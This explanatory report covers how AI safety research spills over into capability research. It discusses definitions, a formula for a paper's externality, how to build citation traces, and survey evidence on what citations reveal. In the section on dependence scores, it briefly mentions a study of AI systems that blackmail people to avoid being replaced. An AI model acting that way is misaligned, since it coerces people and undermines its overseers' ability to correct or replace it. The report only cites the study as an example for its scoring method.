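# Tracing how AI safety papers are adopted into capability research and products

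## What is a capability externality, and how could one be observed?

A capability externality is an advance in general AI capability that results from work done for safety. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect of some activity on people who had no say in it. AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems might do, or the chance that people lose control of them. Capability research aims to make the same systems perform better, cost less or handle more tasks. Both groups of researchers train the same kinds of neural network, read each other's papers and often work for the same companies, so an idea that one group publishes for its own reasons can also help the other.

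Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the term by comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its score on a safety measure. Model B improves only on safety, while model C also improves in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. The extra capability in model C is the externality.

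Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. A more truthful model might be more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or more honest. A team that raises truthfulness by raising accuracy has built a better model in the ordinary commercial sense, even if it calls the work safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that a better safety score then no longer shows that the overall risk has fallen. They do not hold that the added capability is bad in itself, since a more capable system might avoid accidents or might do more damage.

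A paper usually counts as safety work if its stated aim is to reduce harm or loss of control, but people can state aims loosely. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) looks back on his time at DeepMind and OpenAI and argues that the line between alignment research (the part of safety research that tries to make systems act as people intend) and capability research has lost most of its meaning. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT's later commercial usefulness counts as an externality only if one accepts that label; otherwise, the project was capability research all along and there was no side effect to measure.

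### Better at tasks, or better at doing what the operator wants

"More capable" can mean that a system does more tasks well, or that the people who run it get more of what they want from it. A study's conclusions can depend heavily on which meaning it uses. Suppose a model always writes correct code when it attempts what its user asked, but half the time it answers a different question. A training method that fixes this doesn't improve the model's coding skill, but it roughly doubles the model's usefulness to the user. The method therefore makes the model much more capable, but only in the second sense.

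The second sense matters because alignment difficulties may themselves limit capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop past human level, raises this possibility on the grounds that nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research or for deployment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from safety work to capability that roughly match the two senses. The first is that safety and capability may be correlated, so raising one raises the other. The second is that developers may repurpose a safety advance to make a system fit to deploy.

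The second sense can settle by definition whether safety research advances capabilities. Much safety research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. If doing what people intend is a capability, then every success of that research is a capability gain, and checking how often the side effect occurs is pointless. The first sense keeps the question open, but it leaves out a concern of people worried about externalities, that a usable product earns the money that pays for the next, larger model.

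Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves use the term in more than one sense. Their definition of general capabilities is mostly about skill at tasks, yet the questionnaire in their appendix lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" alongside reasoning and planning. They also apply the questionnaire to a paper on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network. They judge the method unlikely to improve general capabilities, but add that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and so to build more weapons with it. In that scenario, people become more willing to deploy the model even though it is no more skilled than before.

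The same facts can therefore count as a large externality or none, depending on whether "capability" means skill or usefulness to the operator. This choice matters most for the standard example in this literature, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer or that a model of their judgements rates highly. A study that measures skill and usefulness separately at least lets readers see which one accounts for the externality.

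### Why anyone wants to know the size

A funder may accept a small side effect but refuse a large one. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million American grant programme run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, applied a version of this principle by excluding proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The rule excludes a truthfulness project that works by raising accuracy, but it does not clearly exclude a project that improves safety directly and also gives other people a better way to train models. To screen for projects of the second kind, a funder would need some idea of how often they occur and how much they matter.

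The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require AI companies to devote a percentage of their computing power to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of such rules, in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers (50, 5 and 45 percent in the reference case). In the model, a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. Such spillovers change the rule's economic cost, and so which allocations the regulator can afford. Gan's results come from a calibrated scenario and don't measure the real spillover, but they indicate that the regulator would pay to learn its size. Gan also points out that a regulator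 can detect and count computing power, but will find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

Governments face a similar problem when they consider working with rivals on safety, as the United States and China might. Bucknall and colleagues note that a state might hold back because the joint work could advance the most capable systems everywhere, or because the rival might gain more from it. Individual researchers voice similar doubts about particular topics. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, one respondent feared that work on predicting when new AI abilities will emerge would lead to advances that offset its safety benefits. One respondent is very thin evidence of what the field thinks, but this worry, like most of its kind, is a guess about what other people will later do with the research.

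### Forecasts and ex post evidence

Most claims about capability externalities are forecasts. A careful example is the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. Six of its questions are about how the work bears on general capabilities, and in one of them researchers describe a way the work could speed up those capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise researchers to measure whether a new method improves a model's score on an ordinary benchmark as well as on the safety measure.

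The test is worth running, but it measures only the effect a method has when its inventors use it. A paper that explains how part of a neural network works, and trains no new model, has no score to report, but another group might use the explanation to design a better network a year later.

Ex post evidence is evidence gathered after publication about what a paper led to. It comes too late to affect the decision to publish that paper, but it can be used to check the forecasts and so improve the next decision about a similar paper.

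One of the sample sheets covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and others published in 2021. To run their experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library so that it could generate text with the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. In the sheet, they concede that this "contributes to general capabilities research" but dismiss the effect because other tools already gave similar speedups. That may well be right, but they are judging their own paper. An outsider could later check whether anyone else used the modified code and whether the alternatives were really as good.

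A second sheet covers a 2019 paper on detecting unusual inputs, by the same two researchers and a colleague. It lists the risk that the work would feed into active learning, a way of choosing which data to train on, and reports that "there has not been much crossover to date". This goes slightly further than the first sheet because it is an after-the-fact observation, but the sheet gives no count or description of where they looked.

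### From a paper to a gain

A safety paper has advanced capability only if someone working on capability read it, or at least learned its content, and used something from it to make a system better. The improvement must also have come sooner than it would have without the paper. The person who used the paper would ordinarily have cited it, though a citation may only mention a paper in passing.

If almost any step between a safety paper and a capability gain is missing, there is no externality. Citation is the exception, because it is evidence of influence and not a cause of it. Ngo's understanding is that ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. Engineers who inherit code from colleagues can make full use of the earlier work without citing it.

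A simple formula puts the pieces together. For a paper *p*,

$$E(p) = \sum_{u} G(u) \times D(p,u)$$

Here *E(p)* is the paper's externality, and the sum runs over every later use *u* of the paper in capability work. Citing the paper without using it adds nothing to the sum.

*G(u)* is the gain from that use, meaning how much better or cheaper it made a system. Measuring it requires choosing a unit, such as computing power saved or points on a benchmark, and deciding which sense of "capable" applies. The gain can be negative if the paper led a capability team to pursue an approach that failed.

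*D(p,u)* is the share of the gain that depended on the paper, normally between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 if the team would have found the same trick the next day, and 1 if nobody would have found it while it was still useful. Most cases presumably lie between. If the gain builds up evenly over the months a method is in use, the share is the number of months by which the paper brought the method forward, divided by the number of months in use.

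The last term can greatly change the result. Suppose two companies adopt a training method from a safety paper, and each uses it for 20 months. The first saves 100 units of computing power, but its engineers were close to the idea and would have had it 2 months later. The share is therefore 2/20, and the paper's contribution is 10 units. The second company saves only 40 units but would have needed another 10 months, so the share is 10/20 and the contribution is 20 units. The total externality is 30 units. Adding up the savings without the last term would give 140 units and wrongly identify the first company as the main channel.

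Investigators have to infer *D*, because nobody can observe the world in which the paper did not appear. They can use evidence such as how soon an independent group arrived at the same idea. This inference is open to abuse. Ngo complains that people inside AI companies reasoned about what would have happened otherwise in whatever way suited them, and that this is easy to do because the past could have gone many ways.

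He also questions the usual defence of an acceleratory step, which is that someone else would have taken it anyway. In the case of ChatGPT, he argues, that someone would most likely have been another group of researchers who also saw themselves as working on alignment and were offering the same excuse. If three safety teams are each about to publish the same method, *D* is near zero for each of their papers, yet the method might have come years later had none of the three teams existed. Adding up the papers' externalities can also give too high a total. When a gain depends on both of two papers, each has a share of 1, so adding them counts the gain twice. The formula therefore gives a sensible answer for one paper at a time, but the externality of a whole field is not the sum of the externalities of its papers. Estimating it requires imagining what would have happened without the whole field,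 which is much more speculative.

### Adoption, testimony and citations

Three kinds of ex post evidence bear on this chain, and they bear on different parts of it.

Adoption is the use of a method in training or running a system that people outside the research team use. If a company's technical report lists a safety method among its training steps, that shows the method was used. If the report also compares the model with and without the method, the comparison gives an estimate of *G*. But companies choose what to disclose, and even a report with this comparison may not cover where the engineers got the idea or what they would have done otherwise.

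Testimony, meaning what researchers say influenced them, can in principle cover the whole chain. It can reveal reading and borrowing that left no public trace, as with the WebGPT code. It is also the only one of the three that addresses *D* directly, because an interviewer can ask an engineer what the team would have tried instead. The answer is still an opinion about what would have happened, often from someone with a stake in it. Ngo was at OpenAI at the time, but he gives the point about the code as his understanding, and he is arguing against the field he came from. Those who defended the work also had reasons to remember it favorably.

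Citations provide less evidence than adoption or testimony about whether a safety paper led to a capability gain. A citation shows that a later paper's author knew the earlier paper existed, but not that they read it carefully. Finding out whether they used it requires reading the passage around the citation, which usually gives little information about the size of the gain and even less about its timing. Citations also miss work that companies keep unpublished. But they are public and dated, and an investigator can collect them by one rule for thousands of papers, including those that led nowhere. Evidence from adoption and testimony tends to start from well-known successes, so it is a poor guide to how often safety papers lead to capability gains.

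## How is a citation trace from safety papers to capability papers built?

To build a citation trace, an investigator chooses a group of safety papers, called the seed set, and finds the later papers that cite them. The investigator then sorts these papers by field and by how they use the cited work, to separate the capability papers that took something from safety research from the many that only mention it.

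As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic trace of this kind for AI safety. Researchers have counted safety papers for years. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant rise in activity since 2015. A much larger tracker from 2026 covers 55,794 papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but it does not link them by citation and lists citation networks as future work. Someone building a trace could still use methods from studies of similar questions, such as how much company research draws on university research, or how much civilian technology draws on military inventions.

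### Which safety papers to start from

The quickest way to choose a seed set is to take papers that experts regard as important. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of how influential alignment papers treat human values, started from four papers chosen by its authors' judgement and because each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. This method suits a close reading of influential texts, but it would inflate an estimate of capability externalities, because papers that capability researchers took up are more likely to have passed 1,000 citations. Three of the four papers also have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so a trace from them would mostly measure the influence of RLHF.

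A written rule for choosing safety papers removes some of the bias in the selection. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) set out to collect the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it dealt with making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers, including 31 on improving human feedback and 19 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.

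Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and looked for preprints with certain words in their titles, so they missed papers that the companies had not linked and whose titles lacked those words. One researcher familiar with the area estimated that about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers were missing. Better searching could find those papers, but not unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may hold back safety research because it would also help competitors build more capable systems. A trace that starts from published papers therefore probably misses some of the safety work that contributed most to capabilities.

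The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, includes many more papers in its Research Almanac. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. To find them, ETO wrote simple labelling rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept the rules whose safety labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It then used these rules to label a large set of articles and trained a classifier on the result. Some false positives remain. The definition is also broad, and the prominent research clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The conference tracker puts fairness in a separate class and labels only 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2% of its total.

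The number of company safety papers counted can depend on how safety is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies 255 company papers as "safety & reliability", about three times as many as Delaney and colleagues found, though it also covers a longer period and more companies.

Patent research gives some idea of how a wider definition affects the result. Acosta, Coronado and Marin (2011), in *Potential Dual-Use of Military Technology*, checked whether later patents citing 582 military patents were military or civilian, and found that civilian use varied by country and by type of military technology. Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use inventions*, did the same for 63,615 military inventions. Earlier studies had identified military patents mainly by the patent codes for weapons and ammunition. Caviggioli and colleagues added patents from armed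 forces, patents from firms that earn at least half their revenue from weapons, and any patent whose text contained defence terms.

Civilian patents had cited 42% of the inventions in this wider set. The share was 26.3% in the technical field that includes weapons and ammunition and 64.1% in electrical engineering. An investigator who searched only the weapons codes would have greatly underestimated civilian use of military research. Adoption may vary similarly within AI safety, with more crossover from work on robustness than from work on deceptive AI systems, so a trace should report results for both narrow and wide seed sets.

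### Finding the papers that cite them

OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, records which papers cite which. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) used it in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* to study 17,783 papers from three leading language processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. They retrieved 479,923 references and identified the authors' institutions for 97% of those references, partly by looking up where an author worked in the year of publication.

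Zhao and colleagues worked backwards from each paper to its reference list. A safety trace would more naturally work forwards, from each seed paper to everything that cites it. Working backwards from a sample of capability papers is also useful because it shows how many of their references went to other sources. To label the papers, outsiders can use an add-on described in ETO's *Documentation*, which marks OpenAlex works as likely to concern AI or AI safety. They need it because the corpus behind the almanac, which has over 280 million articles, is not public.

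The investigator also has to decide what counts as a paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped who works with whom in the two fields. It left out preprints to keep to peer-reviewed work and to avoid counting a paper twice when it appeared first as a preprint and then at a conference. A safety trace that did the same would miss a lot of work, since many safety researchers publish only preprints, reports or blog posts. The conference tracker has the same gap, with 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are not trustworthy.

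Blog posts are harder to trace because citation indexes cover them poorly. A 2026 study of 521 safety papers and posts found citation counts for only 409 and left the rest blank. Entering zeros would have made areas that publish on blogs look as if nobody used their work.

Dates need checking too. Caviggioli and colleagues found that in 8% of civilian citations, the citing invention appeared to be older than the one it cited, possibly because someone had added the citation during a long application. Preprints can also appear older than the work they cite, since authors often revise them and add references years later.

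A citation points from the later paper to the earlier one, while knowledge moves the other way, and the two directions are easy to confuse. In one passage, Zhao and colleagues describe a ratio as the flow of knowledge from industry to academia, but they calculate it from industry's citations of academic papers, which would be evidence of academia informing industry. Roytburg and Miller counted joint authorship instead of citations, partly to avoid such problems with direction. That works well for their question, but joint authorship can't replace citations in a study of externalities because it doesn't record who learned from whom.

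### Telling safety from capability

An investigator can sort the citing papers into fields by having a language model read each title and abstract. The tracker did this with four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It also published the instructions and the model's reasons for each paper, so others can check the decisions or change the instructions and rerun the model.

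The result depends heavily on the second class, which would include borderline work like Hendrycks and Mazeika's truthfulness example. Delaney and colleagues, like Ngo, see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. The general capabilities class is also difficult, because every accepted paper must be assigned to a class. This one therefore presumably includes pure theory and applications to narrow scientific problems, neither of which makes AI systems more capable in general. Anyone building a trace would need to sort this class again to find the papers that do.

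Moving the boundary between safety and capability changes both ends of the trace. If truthfulness papers count as safety, the citations they receive are added to the trace, but they no longer count as capability papers when they cite other safety work, so the total could go up or down. One way to reduce this problem is to keep a mixed class and report it separately. Zhao and colleagues did this for papers with both university and company authors, which in recent years received about 30% of all citations. Roytburg and Miller divided the number of safety keywords each paper matched by its total safety and ethics matches, and called the paper mixed if the result fell between 0 and 1. Similar keyword lists for safety and capability would at least identify the papers that a person needs to read.

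Small error rates matter because safety papers are so rare. If a language model wrongly labelled just 1% of the tracker's 53,466 non-safety papers as safety, it would add about 535 papers to the safety class, increasing its present size by nearly a quarter. If most of those were capability papers, most of their citations would also come from capability papers, and each of these citations would wrongly appear in the trace as a crossing from safety to capability. People should therefore read the seed papers, especially the most cited ones, and use automatic labels, which take less work, for the citing papers, where a single mistake adds or removes only a few citations.

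### Deciding what counts as use

The investigator must next read the passage around each citation to decide what the citing authors did with the earlier work. They may have mentioned it as background, compared their own method with it, run its code or data, adopted its method, or built on its finding. Only the last three are plausibly uses, and even running a safety dataset to report a score may do nothing for capability. Because a citation often shows little influence, the choice of which categories to count can change the total severalfold.

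Reading every citation is rarely practical. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Researchers usually read a random sample instead, and two people code some of the same papers to see whether they agree. Zhao and colleagues used a comparable method to mark every method, tool, dataset and measure mentioned in 50 papers. Pairs of readers reached agreement scores between 0.83 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team then trained a model to find such names in the remaining papers. The same technique could find capability papers that use a safety method by name without citing its source. Deciding whether a citation reflects real use takes more judgement than spotting a name, so agreement would probably be lower.

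A yes-or-no code also doesn't distinguish between safety work that a capability paper needed and work that was merely convenient. The study of 521 safety contributions suggests a finer scale, although it measured influence in the opposite direction, asking how far safety research depends on having the most capable AI models. The papers and posts date from 2019 to 2025 and come from three annual reviews of the field. A language model scored 477 of them from 1 to 4, and the other 44 had too little evidence to score. The right-hand column below adapts the scale to measure how far a capability paper depends on safety work.

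| Score | How a safety result depends on capable AI models | Share of the 477 | Turned round: how a capability result depends on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs no experiments on AI models | 12.4% | It draws on no safety research |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models are enough | 52.0% | It draws on safety research, but ordinary methods would have done as well |
| 3 | More capable models strengthen it, but the main finding also holds without them | 32.9% | A safety method improves it, but the main gain also appears without that method |
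| 4 | Only a leading model could establish the main finding | 2.7% | The main gain needs a safety method for which no substitute existed |

Under the original rules, a paper that uses a leading model scores 4 only if it contains evidence that a weaker model would not have worked. For example, a study of AI systems that blackmail people to avoid replacement scored 3 because some of the older models in it behaved the same way. The reversed scale should be equally strict, so that a capability paper does not get a 4 merely for adopting RLHF. The score would then roughly measure *D*, the share of a gain that depended on the safety paper.

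The reversed scale would be harder to apply. A paper normally names the models it tested, and release dates show which ones led the field at the time, but no comparable record shows whether a capability team could have found another method. Even on the original scale, the boundary between 2 and 3 was uncertain. When the study's author scored ten contributions by hand, the language model agreed on five, and every disagreement was between 2 and 3. On a sample of 100, rewording the instructions moved the share scoring 3 from 30% to 40%. On the reversed scale, the same boundary separates a safety method that helped from one that was easy to replace, so it determines much of the externality.

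### Allowing for age and size

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the safety literature is unusually young. The tracker contains 9 safety papers from 2019 and 999 from 2026, even without NeurIPS 2026. The 521-contribution study divides each paper's citations by its age in years, which is simple but assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate.

Citations can take years to appear, so a citation trace has to allow for the delay. Caviggioli and colleagues found that military inventions waited more than three years on average for their first citation, and that civilian citations tended to come later than military ones. They used survival models, which treat an uncited patent as still waiting for a citation rather than as one nobody will ever use. If capability researchers are similarly slow to pick up safety work, a trace that stops after two years will miss many of their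 citations. A simpler precaution than survival models is to compare seed papers from the same year and count citations over the same number of years.

The size of each field also matters, because a larger literature offers more to cite. Zhao and colleagues accounted for this by measuring excess self-citation, which is how much more a sector cites its own papers than their share of all citations would predict. Industry had more excess self-citation than academia. One can make a similar comparison for capability papers citing safety papers. Suppose that 2% of a capability paper's references to these three conferences go to safety papers. Safety papers make up about 0.9% of the tracker's papers from 2019 to 2023, so for a capability paper written in early 2024, 2% would be roughly twice the share expected from random citing. By the end of 2025, safety papers had reached 3% of the accumulated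 total, so the same 2% would be below the random level.

Random citing is a crude baseline, since researchers mostly cite work on their own topic. Roytburg and Miller used a better one. They kept the network of authors fixed, shuffled the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled labels showed as much separation as the real ones. For a citation trace, an investigator could shuffle labels only among papers from the same year and on similar topics.

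Dividing citation counts by the wrong total can reverse a finding. In *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020) counted citations between the military and civilian patents of the largest defence companies. Civilian patents made 738 citations to patents with a military component, 11.1% of the 6,638 citations those patents received in the sample. Military patents made 375 citations to civilian patents, 0.16% of the 232,561 citations that civilian patents received. They conclude that knowledge flows much more intensely from military to civilian inventions than in the other direction.

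The counts differ only by a factor of two, but the percentages differ by a factor of about 70, mostly because the second total is 35 times larger. If the counts are instead divided by the number of citing patents (99,556 civilian and 2,426 military), the more intense flow runs in the opposite direction. The average military patent cites civilian work about 20 times as often as the average civilian patent cites military work.

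These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 11.1% is the civilian share of the use of military knowledge, while the last comparison measures how much each kind of inventor relies on the other. The same ambiguity would arise in AI, where capability papers far outnumber safety papers. Safety research could make up only a tiny part of what capability researchers read, even if most of its influence were on capability research. For someone deciding whether to fund safety research, the useful figure is the number of capability uses per safety paper.

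### Following an idea through more than one paper

A capability team may learn of a safety paper's idea through a later paper and cite only the later one. The claim that research on induction heads influenced later model designs depends partly on such indirect chains. An investigator follows them by repeating the citation search from each citing paper.

If every paper is cited by 20 others, one seed paper leads to 20 papers after one step, 400 after two and 8,000 after three, ignoring overlaps. After a few steps, nearly everything in machine learning is connected to nearly everything else, and the connections are meaningless. The trace stays much smaller if it follows a citation only when the citing paper actually uses the cited work. If a tenth of citations at each step are uses, the same seed leads to 2 papers, then 4, then 8.

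Even if each paper in a chain uses work from the one before it, the last may use nothing from the original safety paper. The second team may combine a safety method with an idea of its own, and the third may borrow only the new idea. The investigator should therefore identify what was passed along, such as a training step or a measurement, and check that the last paper still uses it. The total also depends on whether the investigator counts a capability paper once or several times when different routes lead to it from the same seed, and on how they avoid double counting when a paper in the middle also belongs to the seed set.

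### An invented example with two areas

The figures in this table are invented. They describe two areas of safety research whose papers are equally old, so age plays no part.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 200 | 50 |
| Citations from capability papers | 2,400 | 300 |
| Citations per safety paper | 12 | 6 |
| Share of citations that use the method | 5% | 40% |
| Uses | 120 | 120 |
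| Uses per safety paper | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Area A has more citations than area B, both in total and per paper. However, when we count only citations in which the citing paper uses the cited work, each area has 120, and B has four times as many per paper as A. An investigator who counted all citations would instead report that A does more for capability.

Areas A and B have contributed the same number of uses to capability research so far. B has more uses per paper, so a funder considering one more paper in each area has more reason to worry about B, provided the next paper resembles the average one. Neither figure measures how much each use was worth. One use in area A might have saved more computing power than all 120 in area B.

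The tie is also uncertain because the investigator would probably have read only a sample. Suppose they read 100 citations from each area and found 5 uses in A and 40 in B. If the sample from A had contained two more uses, the estimate for the whole area would have risen from 120 to 168. Two more uses in the sample from B would have raised its estimate only from 120 to 126. An area with many citations and few uses therefore needs a much larger sample than one where citing papers often adopt the method.

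## How often does a citation mean that a paper was used?

In the largest survey on this question, researchers said that about half of the works they had cited had little or no influence on their own work. Nobody appears to have asked capability researchers the same question about the safety papers they cite. But surveys of scientists, inventors and company laboratories give a rough idea of how reliably a citation indicates use, and of what use goes uncited.

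### What authors say about their own references

In 2018, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each of them about two works they had cited (*How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, 2022). They received answers from 9,380 researchers about 17,154 citations, mostly to papers in 15 fields. Respondents rated how much each work had influenced the research choices in their paper, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it had motivated the whole project).

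Excluding self-citations, 54% of the ratings were 1 or 2, where a 2 might mean an extra sentence in the discussion. Another 17.6% were 4 or 5, meaning that the cited work shaped at least a core part of the paper, such as its choice of method. So about 46% of citations reflect "use" if moderate influence is enough, and about 18% if the influence must be major.

Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect major influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate the chance at 6.2% for a paper cited once, 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Raw citation counts therefore understate how much more influence highly cited papers have than rarely cited ones.

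Fame itself may be part of the reason. In the survey, a random 15% of respondents saw each work's citation count. A low count made them rate the work's quality lower, while a high count made little difference. Respondents also knew less about the content of works they thought poor, and people are unlikely to be influenced by a work they haven't read closely.

In an earlier version of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors said they had found 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, and rated those as less influential. A study of safety papers could therefore ask capability teams when they found each paper they cited, because a paper found while writing up the results can't have given them the method.

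None of the 15 fields was computer science, and the closest were electrical engineering and telecommunications. Only about 15% of the researchers who received the email finished the survey. The 54% figure is the best starting guess for AI, but the true share could easily be quite different.

### Comparing citations with a placebo

Ratings like these are hard to interpret on their own, because people may report some influence from any paper on their topic. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) dealt with this in *The Meaning of Patent Citations* by using a placebo. They asked inventors with American patents from 1993 about three earlier patents each, two of which the inventor's own patent had cited. The third was the placebo, an uncited patent from the same technology class and year as one of the cited ones. The questionnaire described all three as cited.

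Inventors answered four questions about each earlier patent, covering how familiar they were with the work, when and how they had learned of it, and what they had gained from it. Jaffe and colleagues scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 and added the scores. Cited patents averaged 2.21 points out of 8, and placebos averaged 0.53.

A citation therefore carries information. But someone who surveyed inventors only about cited patents would have credited all 2.21 points to citation, even though the uncited placebo patents scored about a quarter of that. Some of the placebo score probably comes from faulty memory, and some may reflect real knowledge of the uncited patents.

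Inventors had learned of about 38% of the cited patents before or during their own work, and had not heard of nearly a third until they received the survey. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that roughly a quarter of citations reflected a clear flow of knowledge, another quarter may have reflected one, and about half reflected no communication that the inventor could perceive.

This half and Teplitskiy and colleagues' 54% measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined. Patent lawyers and examiners add many citations that the inventor never sees. Researchers mostly choose their own references, so they should at least have heard of the works they cite, but they can easily have heard of a paper without changing their research because of it.

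Jaffe and colleagues also surveyed inventors whose patents others had cited. On average, these inventors rated the likelihood that their work had been known or used at 3.2 out of 5, while citing inventors averaged 2.5 on a similar question. Either group could be wrong. Citing inventors, for example, may understate how much they drew on earlier work because admitting it makes their own inventions look less original.

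The same design would work for AI. For each capability paper that cites a safety paper, an investigator could pick a placebo, a safety paper from the same year and on the same topic that the capability paper does not cite. The investigator would then ask the capability paper's authors how much each safety paper had influenced them, without telling them which was the placebo. If they reported nearly as much influence from the placebo, the citation would be evidence of little more than work on a related topic.

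### Influence without a citation

The surveys so far mainly reveal citations without influence, which Roach and Cohen (2012) call errors of commission in *Lens or Prism?*. They also looked for errors of omission, in which knowledge is used but not cited. They compared the patents of 676 company laboratories with a 1994 survey in which the laboratories' managers estimated how many of their projects had used research from universities and other public institutions.

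The two measures had a correlation of up to 0.87 across industries, but at most 0.16 among companies in the same industry. Citations could therefore show that biotechnology relied on public research more than most industries did, but they were a poor guide to which biotechnology company relied on it most.

Citations missed some kinds of use more than others. Citations to scientific papers and other documents rose with a laboratory's reliance on publications and conferences, but not with its reliance on consulting, contract research or joint projects with academics. They reflected public research that had given a company the idea for a new project, but missed research that had helped it finish an existing one. Roach and Cohen find that using citations instead of the survey can greatly underestimate how much public research helps companies innovate.

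Both gaps probably matter in AI. A safety researcher at an AI company can explain a method directly to a colleague, much as WebGPT's developers could hand over code. A safety method that fixes a problem late in training helps finish a project already under way, and patent citations missed that kind of help.

Papers can also lose citations as they become famous. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched physics papers for "hidden citations", phrases that refer to a known discovery without citing the paper that introduced it. They provisionally estimate that the papers introducing these discoveries had, on average, about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. Physicists cited a topic's source less often the more they discussed the topic. A capability paper that names RLHF without citing a source for it would contain a hidden citation.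 Checking the references of the works a paper cites recovers some of this credit, since around 60% of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the original.

Citations can overcount or undercount how often companies use a paper, depending on how much those companies publish. Suppose that 100 company teams use a method from a safety paper, and another 100 would cite the paper without using it. If all 200 publish, the paper gets 200 citations, twice the number of real uses. If only a fifth of each group publishes, it gets 40 citations, less than half the number of real uses. As companies publish less, fewer of them cite the paper without using it, but more uses go unrecorded, so undercounting is likely to become the larger error. The paper's citation total may not fall, because university researchers keep publishing, and some of them also cite the paper without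 using it.

Some evidence suggests that companies have been moving away from conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies were turning to other outlets, noting that the reports on LLaMA and GPT-4 did not appear at conferences. A two-point drop is weak evidence, and the data stop in 2022. The data also rely on acknowledgements, which may miss papers that company staff wrote as part of their jobs.

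Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but by the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, against 5.03 for work cited by unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. Work that is never published would distort a citation trace far more than either of these patterns.

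### Careless citations and machine-written ones

Authors sometimes misreport the papers they cite. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) matched about 13 million citing sentences with the closest claim in the cited paper and scored their agreement from 1 to 5. Most scores were around 3.5. Agreement was higher when the cited paper was recent, free to read and in the citing author's field.

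Chen and colleagues also found a "telephone effect". Authors who cited both an original paper and a later paper that described it reported the original slightly less accurately than authors who cited only the original. The difference was 0.06 points, but it suggests that some authors learn about a paper from other people's summaries. For a study of externalities, accuracy is at best an indirect clue. Chen and colleagues looked only at citations that report a finding as background, and a capability team can describe a safety paper inaccurately but still run its code regularly.

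Language models now write some references, and some of the works they cite do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimate that in 2025 alone, papers in four large collections cited 146,932 nonexistent works. Among AI papers, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found such references in nearly 300 papers from three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

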